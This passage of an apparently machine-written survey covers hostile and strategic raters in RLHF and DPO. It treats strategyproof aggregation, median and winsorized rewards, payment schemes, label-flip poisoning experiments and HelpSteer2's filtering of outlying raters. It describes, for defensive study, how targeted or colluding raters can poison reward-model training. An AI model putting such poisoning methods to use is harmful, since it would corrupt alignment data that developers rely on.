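Competitive judging is closer to ordinary rating work. *Taste or Strategy?* (2026) models figure skating panels that drop the highest and lowest of nine judges' scores, where one judge favours a skater from the same country. About 97% of a median-sized bias reaches the trimmed score. A modest bias seldom makes a judge's score the highest of nine, and a score that stays in counts for a seventh of the average instead of a ninth. For a very small bias, this extra weight exactly offsets the chance of being dropped, and the bias is likewise undiminished if the panel winsorizes one score at each end. Trimming does limit large biases. In this model, even an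 enormous one could raise the result by only about 0.2 standard deviations of the judges' scores.

### Misreporting with comparisons

A rater who compares responses can't overstate how strongly they prefer one, but can choose which comparisons to falsify. Suppose three raters compare every pair of four responses. Two of them rank the responses A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their total wins. A has 8 wins and B has 7, so A comes first.

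Now the third rater claims to prefer both C and D to A. A drops to 6 wins and B keeps its 7, so B comes first. The rater compared A with B truthfully and lied only about pairs that didn't include B. Ranking by total wins is called the Borda count, and voters can manipulate it by placing a strong rival last. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that standard preference learning implicitly follows this rule when raters differ in ways the data doesn't capture, which gives raters reasons to misreport.

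Raters can also exaggerate the strength of a preference. The Bradley-Terry model infers strength from consistency, so a rater who always picks the longer of two responses appears to care about length without limit.

### One strategic rater among many

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who exploit this. In their setting there are $k$ raters, and each makes $n$ comparisons that the developer has chosen. Rewards are linear in known features, as in the earlier discussion of leverage, but each rater $i$ has their own weights $\theta_i$ and values a response at $\theta_i^\top\phi(x,y)$. A rater misreports by answering as if their weights were different. The developer wants the policy, a rule for choosing responses such as a trained language model, that gives raters the highest average value:

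$$W(\pi)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}J_i(\pi)$$

Here $J_i(\pi)$ is the average value that rater $i$ gets from policy $\pi$.

The Pessimistic Social Welfare method estimates each rater's weights and maximizes a cautious estimate of the average value to raters. It isn't strategyproof. Suppose response A has features (0.5, 0.5) and response B has (0.75, 0). One rater cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and another cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1). If both answer honestly, the method picks A, which is worth 0.5 to each. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature and answers according to (1, −1), the reported weights add up to (1, 0), so the method picks B, which is worth 0.75 to the first rater and nothing to the second.

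The harm can be far greater when a rater overstates a feature that nobody cares about. The researchers prove this with an example like this one. Ten of eleven raters give accuracy a weight of 1, and response A has an accuracy of 1. Response B isn't accurate, but it has 0.01 of something that only the eleventh rater values, and it has many bullet points, about which everyone is indifferent. If the eleventh rater consistently answers as if bullet points had a weight of 11, B's reported total is 11 and A's is 10, so the method picks B. The true total value is then 0.01 instead of 10, and the eleventh rater has gained only that 0.01.

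A cap on each rater's estimated weights would prevent this. If no weight could exceed 2, B's reported total would be 2 and A would win easily. This construction works only because one rater can claim a preference at least as strong as those of the ten honest raters combined. But a cap wouldn't help in the two-rater example, where every reported weight is already between −1 and 1. Capping estimated weights limits how much a strategic rater can gain, but it doesn't make honesty the best policy.

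### Why strategyproofness can be expensive

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can do $k$ times worse than the best policy. Their proof uses one prompt with many possible responses, each with its own feature, so raters can rank them in any order. A rater's favourite is worth 1 to them, their second choice almost 1, and every other response almost nothing. In this setting, a strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule.

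According to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose from a fixed set of at most two responses. If it always follows one rater, that rater's favourite may be everyone else's last choice, and their second choice may be everyone else's favourite. The rule can then pick a response with a total value of about 1 when another is worth almost $k$. If the rule only ever chooses between two responses, all raters may consider both nearly worthless.

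Randomizing doesn't avoid the problem. A later theorem by Gibbard shows that a strategyproof rule with an element of chance is a lottery over these two kinds of rule, those that follow one rater and those limited to two responses. Suppose every rater has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. Following a randomly chosen rater gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would give almost $k$. A rule limited to two responses could select that second choice, but if enough responses could be the shared second choice, at least one of them has almost no chance of being selected.

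With ten raters, a strategyproof method may therefore achieve only a tenth of the possible value, no matter how many comparisons it has. This is the worst case, and the loss would be much smaller if the raters had similar preferences.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues study the random rule in more detail in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). The rule is strategyproof because a rater's report matters only if the lottery selects that rater, and a selected rater does best by having told the truth. It also gives raters what they want when they all agree.

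### The median of per-rater reward estimates

The median avoided the impossibility result in the five-rater example because preferences over a single number are simpler than preferences over arbitrary alternatives. Kleine Buening and colleagues look for similar structure in reward models. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, is named after the maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a rater's answers most probable. It has five steps:

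1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry reward to each rater's comparisons, which gives the estimated weights $\hat\theta_i$.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the region of weights that the rater's answers can't rule out.
3. Take one set of weights from each rater's region and find the median weight for each feature separately. Do this for every possible combination and collect the results.
4. For each policy, find its lowest average reward under any of the collected medians.
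5. Choose the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

In the example with eleven raters, and with enough data to make the regions tiny, the median weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. Response A wins, and the report of 11 for bullet points has no effect.

The proof that raters have little reason to lie depends on a strong assumption. The average features of the responses that possible policies produce must fill a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension per feature, so that a policy can raise or lower any feature without affecting the others. The best policy then pushes each feature with a positive median weight to its maximum and each with a negative one to its minimum. Only the sign of the median matters, and a majority of the raters determines it. With unlimited data, honesty is therefore exactly optimal, because exaggerating a preference doesn't change the result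 and reversing it can only move the result away from what the rater wants.

If the weights were winsorized, a rater could still steer the result by misreporting. Suppose five raters give a feature weights of −4, −2, 1, 1 and 2. Winsorizing one value at each end gives a mean of −0.2, so the policy avoids the feature. If one of the raters at 1 claims a weight of 2, the mean rises to 0.2 and the policy favours the feature. The median is 1 in both cases.

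Real features often conflict. For example, a response can't be both very short and very thorough. Raters can then manipulate the median. Take responses A and B with features (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0) again, and three raters with weights (1, 0.4), (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). The median weights are 0.5 and 0.4, which give A a reward of 0.45 and B a reward of 0.375. The first rater prefers B, 0.75 to 0.7. If this rater claims not to care about the second feature, the median weight on that feature falls to 0 and B wins.

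With limited data, there is also some incentive to lie when the box assumption holds, because estimation errors can change the sign of a median. The method's first guarantee limits this incentive. With probability at least $1-\delta$, rater $i$ gains no more from misreporting than

$$\text{constant}\times\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The factor $\kappa_i$ measures coverage. It is large if some policy would produce features about which the rater's comparisons reveal little. Most guarantees for RLHF require good coverage only of the best policy, but a lie could lead to any policy, so this one requires coverage of them all. Raters can't manipulate $\kappa_i$, because it depends on the pairs they see and not on their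 answers.

The second guarantee concerns the quality of the result. If all raters are honest, the average value falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\text{constant}\times\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+\text{constant}\times k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the least informative rater's comparisons cover the best policy. The same limit applies if raters use any strategy that is at least as good for them as every alternative, whatever the others do.

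The first term is the error from using a median when the goal is an average. It shrinks as raters are added if the median and mean of their weights are nearly equal in a large group, as the proof assumes. That assumption holds if the weights are spread symmetrically. But if 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −3, the median stays at 1 and the mean at −0.6 however many people take part.

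The second term is estimation error, which grows with the number of raters. If a developer went from 10 raters to 100, each rater would have to make about 100 times as many comparisons to keep the error roughly constant. The error also grows with the number of features. With 10 raters, 1,000 comparisons each and 99% confidence, the square root in both guarantees is 0.13 for 10 features and 2.0 for 4,096, a plausible number for the final layer of a large reward model. The constants also increase steeply with the range of possible rewards, for the same reason as in the earlier bounds on label flips. The method is therefore better suited to a few raters who each judge many responses on a short list of qualities than to datasets in which thousands of people contribute a few comparisons each.

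Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a related rule that doesn't need the box assumption. For each choice the finished model will face, each rater's reported weights are used to cast a vote for the response they favour. Raters can't gain by overstating a weight, because only the direction of their preference counts. But the rule starts from the reported weights and doesn't address how to estimate them from noisy comparisons. It also requires the developer to know how often each choice will come up.

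### Rewarding accuracy over time

A developer who collects feedback repeatedly can make a rater's future influence depend on past accuracy. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ask each rater for the probability $\hat p$ that one response is better than another. Later the system learns the correct answer $p$, which is 0 or 1, and updates the rater's weight $w$:

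$$w\leftarrow w\,\bigl(1-\alpha(\hat p-p)^2\bigr)$$

With several comparisons per round, it averages the squared errors. The number $\alpha$ controls how severely it punishes mistakes.

The squared error discourages exaggeration. A rater who believes that the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Small changes to the formula can remove this deterrent. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), Hao and Duan show that a standard alternative, which shrinks weights exponentially with the error, rewards raters for overstating strong beliefs. They also show that raters can gain by copying the majority if the system instead estimates each rater's reliability from their agreement with the others.

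Hao and Duan prove that their system's total error over $T$ rounds exceeds that of the most accurate single rater by at most about $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, where $N$ is the number of raters. With ten raters, this bound averages 0.10 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.01 per round over 100,000. The median has no such guarantee, because it doesn't take raters' past accuracy into account.

The result assumes that a correct answer exists and that the system eventually observes it. The 2026 paper uses examples such as traffic reports that road sensors can check, but most questions about which response is better have no comparable check. Hao and Duan also assume that raters want as much weight as possible over time. Someone who wants to change the model's behaviour on one topic could build up weight by answering accurately elsewhere, then use it when misreporting on that topic.

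### Paying for honest reports

Payments can also change a rater's incentives. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of training a single language model. Each group submits its own reward model, and the provider maximizes the total reward minus the usual penalty for drift.

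In one version of this setting, every submitted reward must lie between 0 and 1, and each group's highest must equal 1. This works like a fixed cap, but groups can still gain by exaggerating. A group that values its favourite response at 1 and its least favourite at 0.5 can't raise the first number, so it lowers the second. Sun and colleagues prove that a group can always gain this way if it prefers some responses to others and values every response above 0.

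Their solution extends the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment from auction theory, which charges each participant for the loss their report causes to everyone else. In the earlier example with two raters, the first gained 0.25 by lying to get B. Under a VCG payment, that rater would pay 0.5, because the lie reduces the second rater's value from 0.5 to 0. The first rater would pay nothing for an honest report, since the second rater would have chosen A anyway.

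Sun and colleagues assume that participants know their own reward models and can say in money how much they value an outcome. This may suit organizations that buy a shared service, but a developer who hires raters would have to deduct the charges from their wages. Participants who care enough about the outcome can also pay to get the one they want.

Other researchers use peer prediction, which pays raters for informative answers when no correct answer is available. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) proposes such a payment for comparisons. If a rater reports that A beats B, the payment adds a bonus when a second rater reports that some third response, C, beats B, and subtracts a penalty when another reports that C beats A. If A really is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A, so an honest rater can expect to gain more from bonuses than they lose to penalties.

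The method assumes that a rater's preference is evidence of what others prefer, so people who know their taste is unusual may expect to earn more by hiding it. The guarantee is also weaker than strategyproofness, because honesty is a rater's best choice only if the others are honest. Raters who agree to falsify the same comparisons can confirm one another's answers and collect the bonuses.

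## What experiments with corrupted feedback show

The guarantees for winsorizing concern averages of scores, and most of the theory about comparisons assumes a linear reward. To check whether winsorizing still helps once a reward model has learned from the feedback, researchers could take responses that many people have scored and corrupt a few raters' scores. They could then train one reward model on plain averages and another on winsorized averages, and compare the results. A brief search found no such experiment, so the evidence below is indirect.

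Public datasets rarely have enough raters per response for winsorizing to work as intended, so researchers running such a test would need to collect more scores for each response or simulate the raters.

### A reward model trained on bounded scores

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) report the closest experiment in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. They trained a reward model on HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, after rescaling its scores from 0–4 to a range of −1 to 1. Because the scores were already bounded, the experiment can't measure how much influence a cap removes, but it helps show how much influence attackers keep under those bounds.

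The reward model is simple. BERT, an older language model, turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers. The researchers reduced this list to the 30 directions that varied most, added a constant, and scaled the result $x$ to have a length of at most 1. The predicted reward is $\theta^\top x$. If $s$ is the rescaled score and $z=s\,x$, the loss for one rating is

$$\max(0,\ 1-\theta^\top z)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

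where $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The model learns from one rating at a time. With a step size of $\alpha$, each rating changes the weights as follows:

$$\theta\leftarrow\begin{cases}(1-\alpha\lambda)\,\theta+\alpha z & \text{if }\theta^\top z\le 1\\[2pt](1-\alpha\lambda)\,\theta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Unlike squared error, this loss treats ratings more like weighted votes than numbers to average. A score of 4 pulls the prediction up at full strength until it reaches 1. A score of 3 pulls half as hard, but continues until the prediction reaches 2. A score of 2 has no effect because it becomes 0 after rescaling.

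At each step, an attacker supplies the data point with fixed probability $\varepsilon$. The attacker can watch the model change and adapt to it, and can submit any $z$ with a length of at most 1. The length limit restricts leverage as well as the score, so it is tighter than a cap on scores alone.

Bose and colleagues compute a certificate, which is an upper limit on the average harm that any such attacker can cause in the long run. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the harm when the weights are $\theta$, measured by the model's loss on data the attacker wants it to get wrong. For any function $h$ of the weights,

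$$\text{average harm}\ \le\ \max_{\theta,\,z}\Bigl\{\ell(\theta)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(\theta')\mid\theta,z\bigr]-h(\theta)\Bigr\}$$

where $\theta'$ are the weights after the next step. Once training settles into a stable pattern, $h$ has the same average before and after a step. Adding the difference therefore leaves the average harm unchanged, and an average can't exceed the maximum. Some choices of $h$ give much tighter limits than others, so the researchers search among quadratic functions for a good one.

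The update rule also gives a rough limit on the influence that remains. In the long run, the average weights equal the average pull divided by $\lambda$. If attackers supply a share $\varepsilon$ of the data and each of their points has a length of at most 1, their direct contribution to the average weights has a length of at most $\varepsilon/\lambda$. The researchers considered penalties from 0.003 to 0.06. If attackers supply 5% of the data, the limit is 16.7 at the weakest penalty and 0.83 at the strongest. For comparison, weights of length 1 are enough to give some response a reward of 1. Capping the rescaled scores at −0.5 and 0.5 would halve the limit if attackers had to rate real responses. Raising the penalty from the weakest to the strongest would cut the limit by a factor of 20, but it would also shrink what the model learns from honest raters.

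The HelpSteer results are consistent with this. For both helpfulness and correctness scores, a poor choice of step size and penalty left the reward model vulnerable, according to the certificates and the simulated attacks. Other settings had lower certificates. The scores had the same bounds in every case, so the differences came from other parts of the training process.

A certificate can overstate the harm an attack could do. When Bose and colleagues tested image classifiers with 1% to 5% of the data corrupted, the simulated attacks consistently did less harm than the certified limits. The harm from the worst possible attack lies somewhere between the simulated harm and those limits. The guarantee covers only linear models, and the researchers leave deep networks to future work.

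### Random label flips

In most experiments with comparisons, researchers flip labels at random, which imitates careless raters reasonably well. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measured the effect on reward models when 10% to 50% of the labels were corrupt. The standardized difference between clean and corrupted models was 0.36 at 10% corruption and 0.45 at 50%, so most of the measured effect appeared at the lowest rate. A statistical comparison of one clean and one corrupted model detected the corruption 64% of the time at 10%, and every time at 20% or more.

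The corrupted models became less confident overall but didn't learn the opposite of the honest preferences. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this. If 95% of honest raters prefer one response to another, randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowers that share to 86% and the fitted reward gap from 2.94 to 1.82. The order of the two responses can't reverse, on average, until more than half of the labels are flipped. However, as the honest preferences are lost, rewards can become more closely tied to other patterns, such as length. The correlation between a response's length and its reward was 0.16 in the clean model and 0.39 in a model trained on pure noise.

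Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO, their loss that ignores implausible labels, on randomly flipped labels in three settings. In the first, GPT2-large, a small language model from 2019, continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier replaced human raters, labeling the more positive continuation as preferred. The researchers then flipped 10% to 40% of the 10,000 training labels. Hölder-DPO earned a higher average sentiment score than DPO and several robust variants at every rate, and its score fell only slightly as the rate increased.

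They had also removed every pair whose two sentiment scores differed by 0.1 or less. This favours Hölder-DPO, because its guarantee depends on honest preferences being clear, but human raters judge many nearly tied pairs.

The trained model can also flag implausible labels. The table shows how well this worked with 40% of the labels flipped, for different values of $\gamma$, the setting that controls how strongly the loss down-weights implausible labels. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

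| $\gamma$ | Average sentiment score | Labels flagged | Flagged labels that were false | False labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 (default) | 0.94 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.96 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.95 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

The default setting rarely flagged a correct label as false, but it missed almost half of the false ones. A developer who didn't know the actual flip rate would have had no obvious reason to choose 6 instead.

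The second setting was a dialogue dataset with 42,500 training examples, in which GPT-4 had rewritten the poor responses. Fujisawa and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters and again flipped up to 40% of the labels. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with the preferred ones in the dataset. Hölder-DPO did best with both models, and with the larger one it was the only method whose responses won more than half the comparisons.

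The third experiment used larger models and multilingual conversations, with 40% of the labels flipped. An 8-billion-parameter model won 63% of comparisons after training with Hölder-DPO and 58% with ordinary DPO. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 65% and 60%. These are useful gains, but ordinary DPO also performed fairly well despite the flipped labels.

Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset without adding any flips. They estimated that about 25% of the labels were contaminated, and removing the flagged labels improved every training method they tried. Some of these labels may reflect ordinary disagreement. If raters disagree 27% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, then at least 16% of individual labels go against the majority even if nobody makes a mistake. When the researchers inspected flagged pairs, they found many in which both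 responses gave information that a model should have refused to provide, so neither choice was clearly right.

In 2024, Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M, which adds a correction to individual labels, against errors that weren't purely random. For three simulated robots, a program generated comparisons from the true rewards and introduced three kinds of error. In one, mistakes were most common on close pairs. In another, the simulated rater gave too much weight to the end of each clip, a bias that real raters might share. R³M beat the standard method on all three robots with every kind of error. It also improved DPO for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with randomly flipped labels, as judged by another language model.

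### The same number of flips, chosen on purpose

Tests that flip labels at random can greatly underestimate the effect an adversary could have by flipping the same number. Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit replies, flipping 48,000 (30%) of them. They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are. They compared flips chosen at random, flips of the pairs with the highest leverage, and flips chosen to move the model toward a particular goal.

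The table shows how far each trained model is from a model trained with ordinary DPO on the clean data. Distance is measured as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' choices among 100 candidate responses, averaged over 5,000 prompts. Zero means the models behave identically. The penalty in two rows discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

| Method | Random flips | High-leverage flips | Targeted flips |
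|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

With ordinary DPO, targeted flips moved the model seven times as far as random ones. Robust DPO was the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones. It amplifies every label so that random errors cancel on average, but targeted flips don't cancel. At the 30% error rate assumed here, each flip shifts the gradient 2.5 times as far as in ordinary DPO.

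Dr. DPO fails for a different reason. It gives less weight to labels that the model fits poorly. Once the model starts to fit a coordinated set of false labels, it fits the honest labels that contradict them poorly, so those labels lose weight. Any method that uses the model's predictions to identify implausible labels could have the same problem, including Hölder-DPO, which Yang and colleagues didn't test.

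Trimming worked very well when its assumptions were correct. The method discards the comparisons with the highest leverage, so in the second version it removed every false label. The remaining distance of 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data, since trimming the same pairs from the clean dataset gave the same result. But against targeted flips, the discarded pairs contained only 42% of the false labels. Trimming also removed many honest comparisons that would have counteracted the attack, and the model ended up further from the clean one than with no defence.

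The penalty was more effective against targeted flips, reducing the distance to the clean model from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding trimming reduced it only slightly further, to 0.118. But the penalty also moved the model by 0.069 when there were no false labels, which is more than ordinary DPO moved when 30% of labels were flipped at random. WDPO, a method for coping with changes in the mix of users, shows the same trade-off. It had the smallest distance under targeted flips, 0.103, but was already 0.096 from the clean model with no flips.

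A developer therefore has to weigh the harm a defence is certain to do against the risk of an attack. On three datasets, Yang and colleagues found that trimming with a penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were false. When fewer labels were false, the defence could do more harm than the attack. A small group of hostile raters would probably corrupt less than 20% of the labels.

The table shows distance from a reference model, not the quality of responses. This may help explain why Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO here under random flips but better in the tests by Fujisawa and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to judge the responses. The models also differed greatly. Yang and colleagues fitted 384 weights to the output of a small text encoder. For 35,256 of the 160,000 pairs, the encoder gave both responses identical features, probably because it processed only the first 256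 tokens of each prompt and response together, so a long prompt would have left no room for the response.

Ni and Lai tested the softer approach of giving less weight to comparisons that involve unfamiliar features. Their task had only nine options, four possible outcomes and rewards that depended on two features. The program made 6,000 comparisons, and an attacker could flip the labels on 20 of them, or one in 300. One of the four attacks flipped labels at random, and the other three chose strategically which labels to flip.

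The weighted method's total regret, the reward it lost by not always choosing the best option, averaged between 2,603 and 2,700, depending on the attack. A version that was set up for the same number of flips but gave every comparison equal weight had a regret of between 5,367 and 5,505. The weighted method did better in all ten trials of every attack.

The type of attack made little difference to either method, which suggests that most of the loss came from the caution needed to guard against flips rather than the flips themselves. A third method that ignored possible corruption could finish with lower regret, but it was overconfident. With 60 flips, the true reward fell outside the method's range of plausible values in two of ten trials, and with 80 flips it did so in all ten. The experiment shows that weighting comparisons guards against an attack with less regret than treating them all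 alike, but in a short run, ignoring possible corruption may lead to even less regret.

### Clipping the reward after training

Developers more often clip the reward model's output. In one 2025 test, a language model solved 58% of problems on its first attempt without clipping and between 52% and 58% with it, depending on the clipping range. In the *LongR* test described earlier, clipping gave a small improvement. Its effect seems to depend on the task and the rest of the training process.

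These results provide little evidence about hostile raters, because output clipping applies after their feedback has shaped the reward model. Clipping can at most turn a preference they taught the model into a tie. To test whether it protects against hostile raters, researchers would have to corrupt the feedback and then compare training with and without clipping.

### False labels that belong to no one

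In all of these tests, the researchers altered the labels or data points themselves, so no real person was trying to manipulate a model. In several, a classifier or another language model also judged the results. Using a program to flip an exact share of a dataset, such as 30%, doesn't reproduce how human raters get tired, misunderstand instructions or change their behaviour after a warning. The models were small too. The largest had 12 billion parameters and was tested only with random flips, while the main tests of deliberate attacks used linear models with at most a few hundred weights.

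More importantly for winsorizing, most of the experiments with flipped labels don't record which rater gave each label. In real data, some raters are much more reliable than others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability score for each HelpSteer2 rater, where about 0.5 corresponds to guessing. The scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, with a mean of 0.62. In a second dataset, most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8 and some scored below 0.4, but the lowest scores mainly belonged to people who had judged too few items for a stable estimate.

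False labels can be easier to find when they come from only a few raters. Suppose honest raters agree with one another 73% of the time, and one rater in ten reverses every choice. The raters who reverse their choices would agree with honest raters only 27% of the time, and a developer who compared raters would notice. If the same number of false labels were spread evenly over all raters, any two would agree about 65% of the time and nobody would stand out. An experiment that spreads false labels evenly therefore can't test a cap on each rater's influence, or any other defence that depends on knowing who gave each label.

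An attack can also be stronger when its false labels are concentrated on fewer pairs. Suppose five raters judge each pair, honest raters always agree, and 20% of all labels are false. If the false labels fall at random, they form a majority on about 6% of pairs. If a group of attackers can choose which pairs to judge and puts three false labels on each, it reverses the majority label on a third of all pairs. A single attacker may be enough, since researchers found in 2025 that one user's ordinary upvotes and downvotes can change a model's behaviour for everyone.

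## How dataset builders treat outlying raters

NVIDIA's researchers removed outlying scores rather than capping them when they built HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses that people scored from 0 to 4. They kept the scores that agreed best with each other and deleted the rest.

### Keeping the three closest scores

Wang and colleagues had three raters score each response, and added two more if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. The average was 3.41 raters per response, so about a fifth of responses needed the extra two. The researchers then kept only the scores of the three raters who agreed most. If those three still differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness for either response to a prompt, the researchers dropped both responses, which removed about 10% of the samples.

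Wang and colleagues' slides give the example of a response scored 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. The plain mean is 0.8, and the mean of the three closest scores is 0. Winsorizing one score at each end also gives 0. Percentile caps again do less in such a small group. Capping at the 95th percentile, which is 3.2, lowers the mean only to 0.64.

The methods differ more when two scores are far from the rest:

| Five scores | Mean | Winsorized mean, *k* = 1 | Median | Mean of the three closest |
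|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4, 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.67 |
| 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4 | 4 |

NVIDIA's rule is a form of trimming, not winsorizing, because it discards scores. Ordinary trimming removes the same number of scores from each end, which would leave 0, 0 and 4 in the second row. NVIDIA's rule trims by agreement, so it can discard two scores from the same end, and in that row it removes both 4s.

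Averaging only the three closest scores can also let one rater decide the result. Suppose two raters give 0, two give 4, and the fifth gives 1. The three closest scores are 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.33. If the fifth rater gives 3 instead, the three closest are 3, 4 and 4, and the mean rises to 3.67. The same change moves the winsorized mean only from 1.8 to 2.2.

If the researchers chose the three ratings with the closest helpfulness scores, their rule could only have dropped responses with fewer than five usable scores. Any five scores from 0 to 4 include at least three between 0 and 2 or at least three between 3 and 4, so three are always within 2 points of one another. Some responses may have had fewer than five usable scores because the vendor's quality checks removed scores from raters it considered untrustworthy.

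### What the rise in agreement measures

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same response, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference expected if their scores were unrelated. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Because kappa uses squared differences, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1.

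| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scores | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After dropping disputed responses | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The typical gap between two raters fell from about 1.3 points to 1.0 and then to 0.8, assuming the standard deviation of helpfulness scores stayed at 1.3 points, close to its value in the finished dataset.

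The first rise has several causes. The researchers clarified the guidelines, kept only the three closest raters, and had the vendor review every rating at least twice and remove raters who often disagreed with others. They credit only the guidelines in their slides but list all these changes in the paper, so we can't tell how much trimming contributed. Together, the researchers and the vendor excluded about half of the ratings they had collected.

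The second rise comes from dropping responses whose raters disagreed too much on helpfulness. Agreement rose most on helpfulness and on correctness, which is almost perfectly correlated with helpfulness, and hardly changed on complexity and verbosity. If the filter had mainly removed careless work, agreement on complexity and verbosity would probably have risen more.

Removing dissenters raises kappa even when the remaining scores mean nothing. If five raters ignore the response and each toss a coin to choose between 0 and 4, kappa is 0. But at least three of the five scores must match, so keeping only the three closest raises kappa to 1. Raters who agree in advance to submit identical scores also raise it. A high kappa therefore doesn't show that an attack would fail or that the deleted scores were wrong, since some may have been sincere minority views.

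### How many colluding raters it takes

If two of five raters collude to give a 4 and the other three all give a 0, trimming by agreement removes the attack completely. This works only if the honest raters agree closely. In the third row of the first table, they give 1, 2 and 3. The rule keeps 3, 4 and 4 because those scores are closer together, and the result of 3.67 is further from the honest mean of 2 than the plain mean is. If three raters collude on the same score, the trimmed mean always equals that score, as in the last row, while the plain and winsorized means still reflect the two honest scores.

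Most responses had only three raters, so the rule trimmed nothing from their scores. If two honest raters each give a 2, a manipulator can give a 4 without triggering a request for more raters, raising the mean from 2 to 2.67.

Spreading the work over many people helps more. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 raters. If 5% of them were colluding and the vendor assigned responses at random, a response's first three raters would include two or more colluders only 0.7% of the time, and any five raters would include three or more about 0.1% of the time. If 10% were colluding, these figures would be 2.8% and 0.9%. But Wang and colleagues note that the same raters seldom judged the same set of responses, which would make it hard to notice that two people always agree.

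### The same filter on comparisons

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters marked their preference between two responses from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. The researchers averaged the three closest marks and rounded the result to a whole number. They dropped the comparisons where those three marks spanned more than 2 points, which were about 10% of the total. For example, the closest three of −3, −1, 2 and 3 are −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points. They also left out the 22% of comparisons whose average rounded to 0.

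Kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first two steps and to 0.878 after the last. The entire rise came from deleting data, since no one rewrote the guidelines or retrained the raters between these measurements.

Together, the filters keep only comparisons in which all the raters whose marks count chose the same response. If three marks fall on both sides of zero but are no more than 2 points apart, they must be a mix of −1s and 1s. Their average rounds to 0, so the filters remove the comparison.

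The filter protects against reversed preferences. Suppose two honest raters mark −1 and a manipulator marks 3. The plain average of 0.33 would reverse the result, but the filter deletes the comparison. When honest raters agree, attackers can reverse a three-rater comparison only if all three raters are hostile. With four or five raters, three hostile raters are enough.

But a single hostile rater among three can get a comparison removed by disagreeing with the other two, and can choose which comparisons to target. If 5% of raters are hostile, 14% of comparisons with three raters include at least one of them. In the successor dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues also removed any comparison that even one rater had marked "Neither response is valid". One rater can therefore get a comparison removed even when there are five, and at the same 5% rate, 23% of comparisons with five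 raters would include a hostile one.

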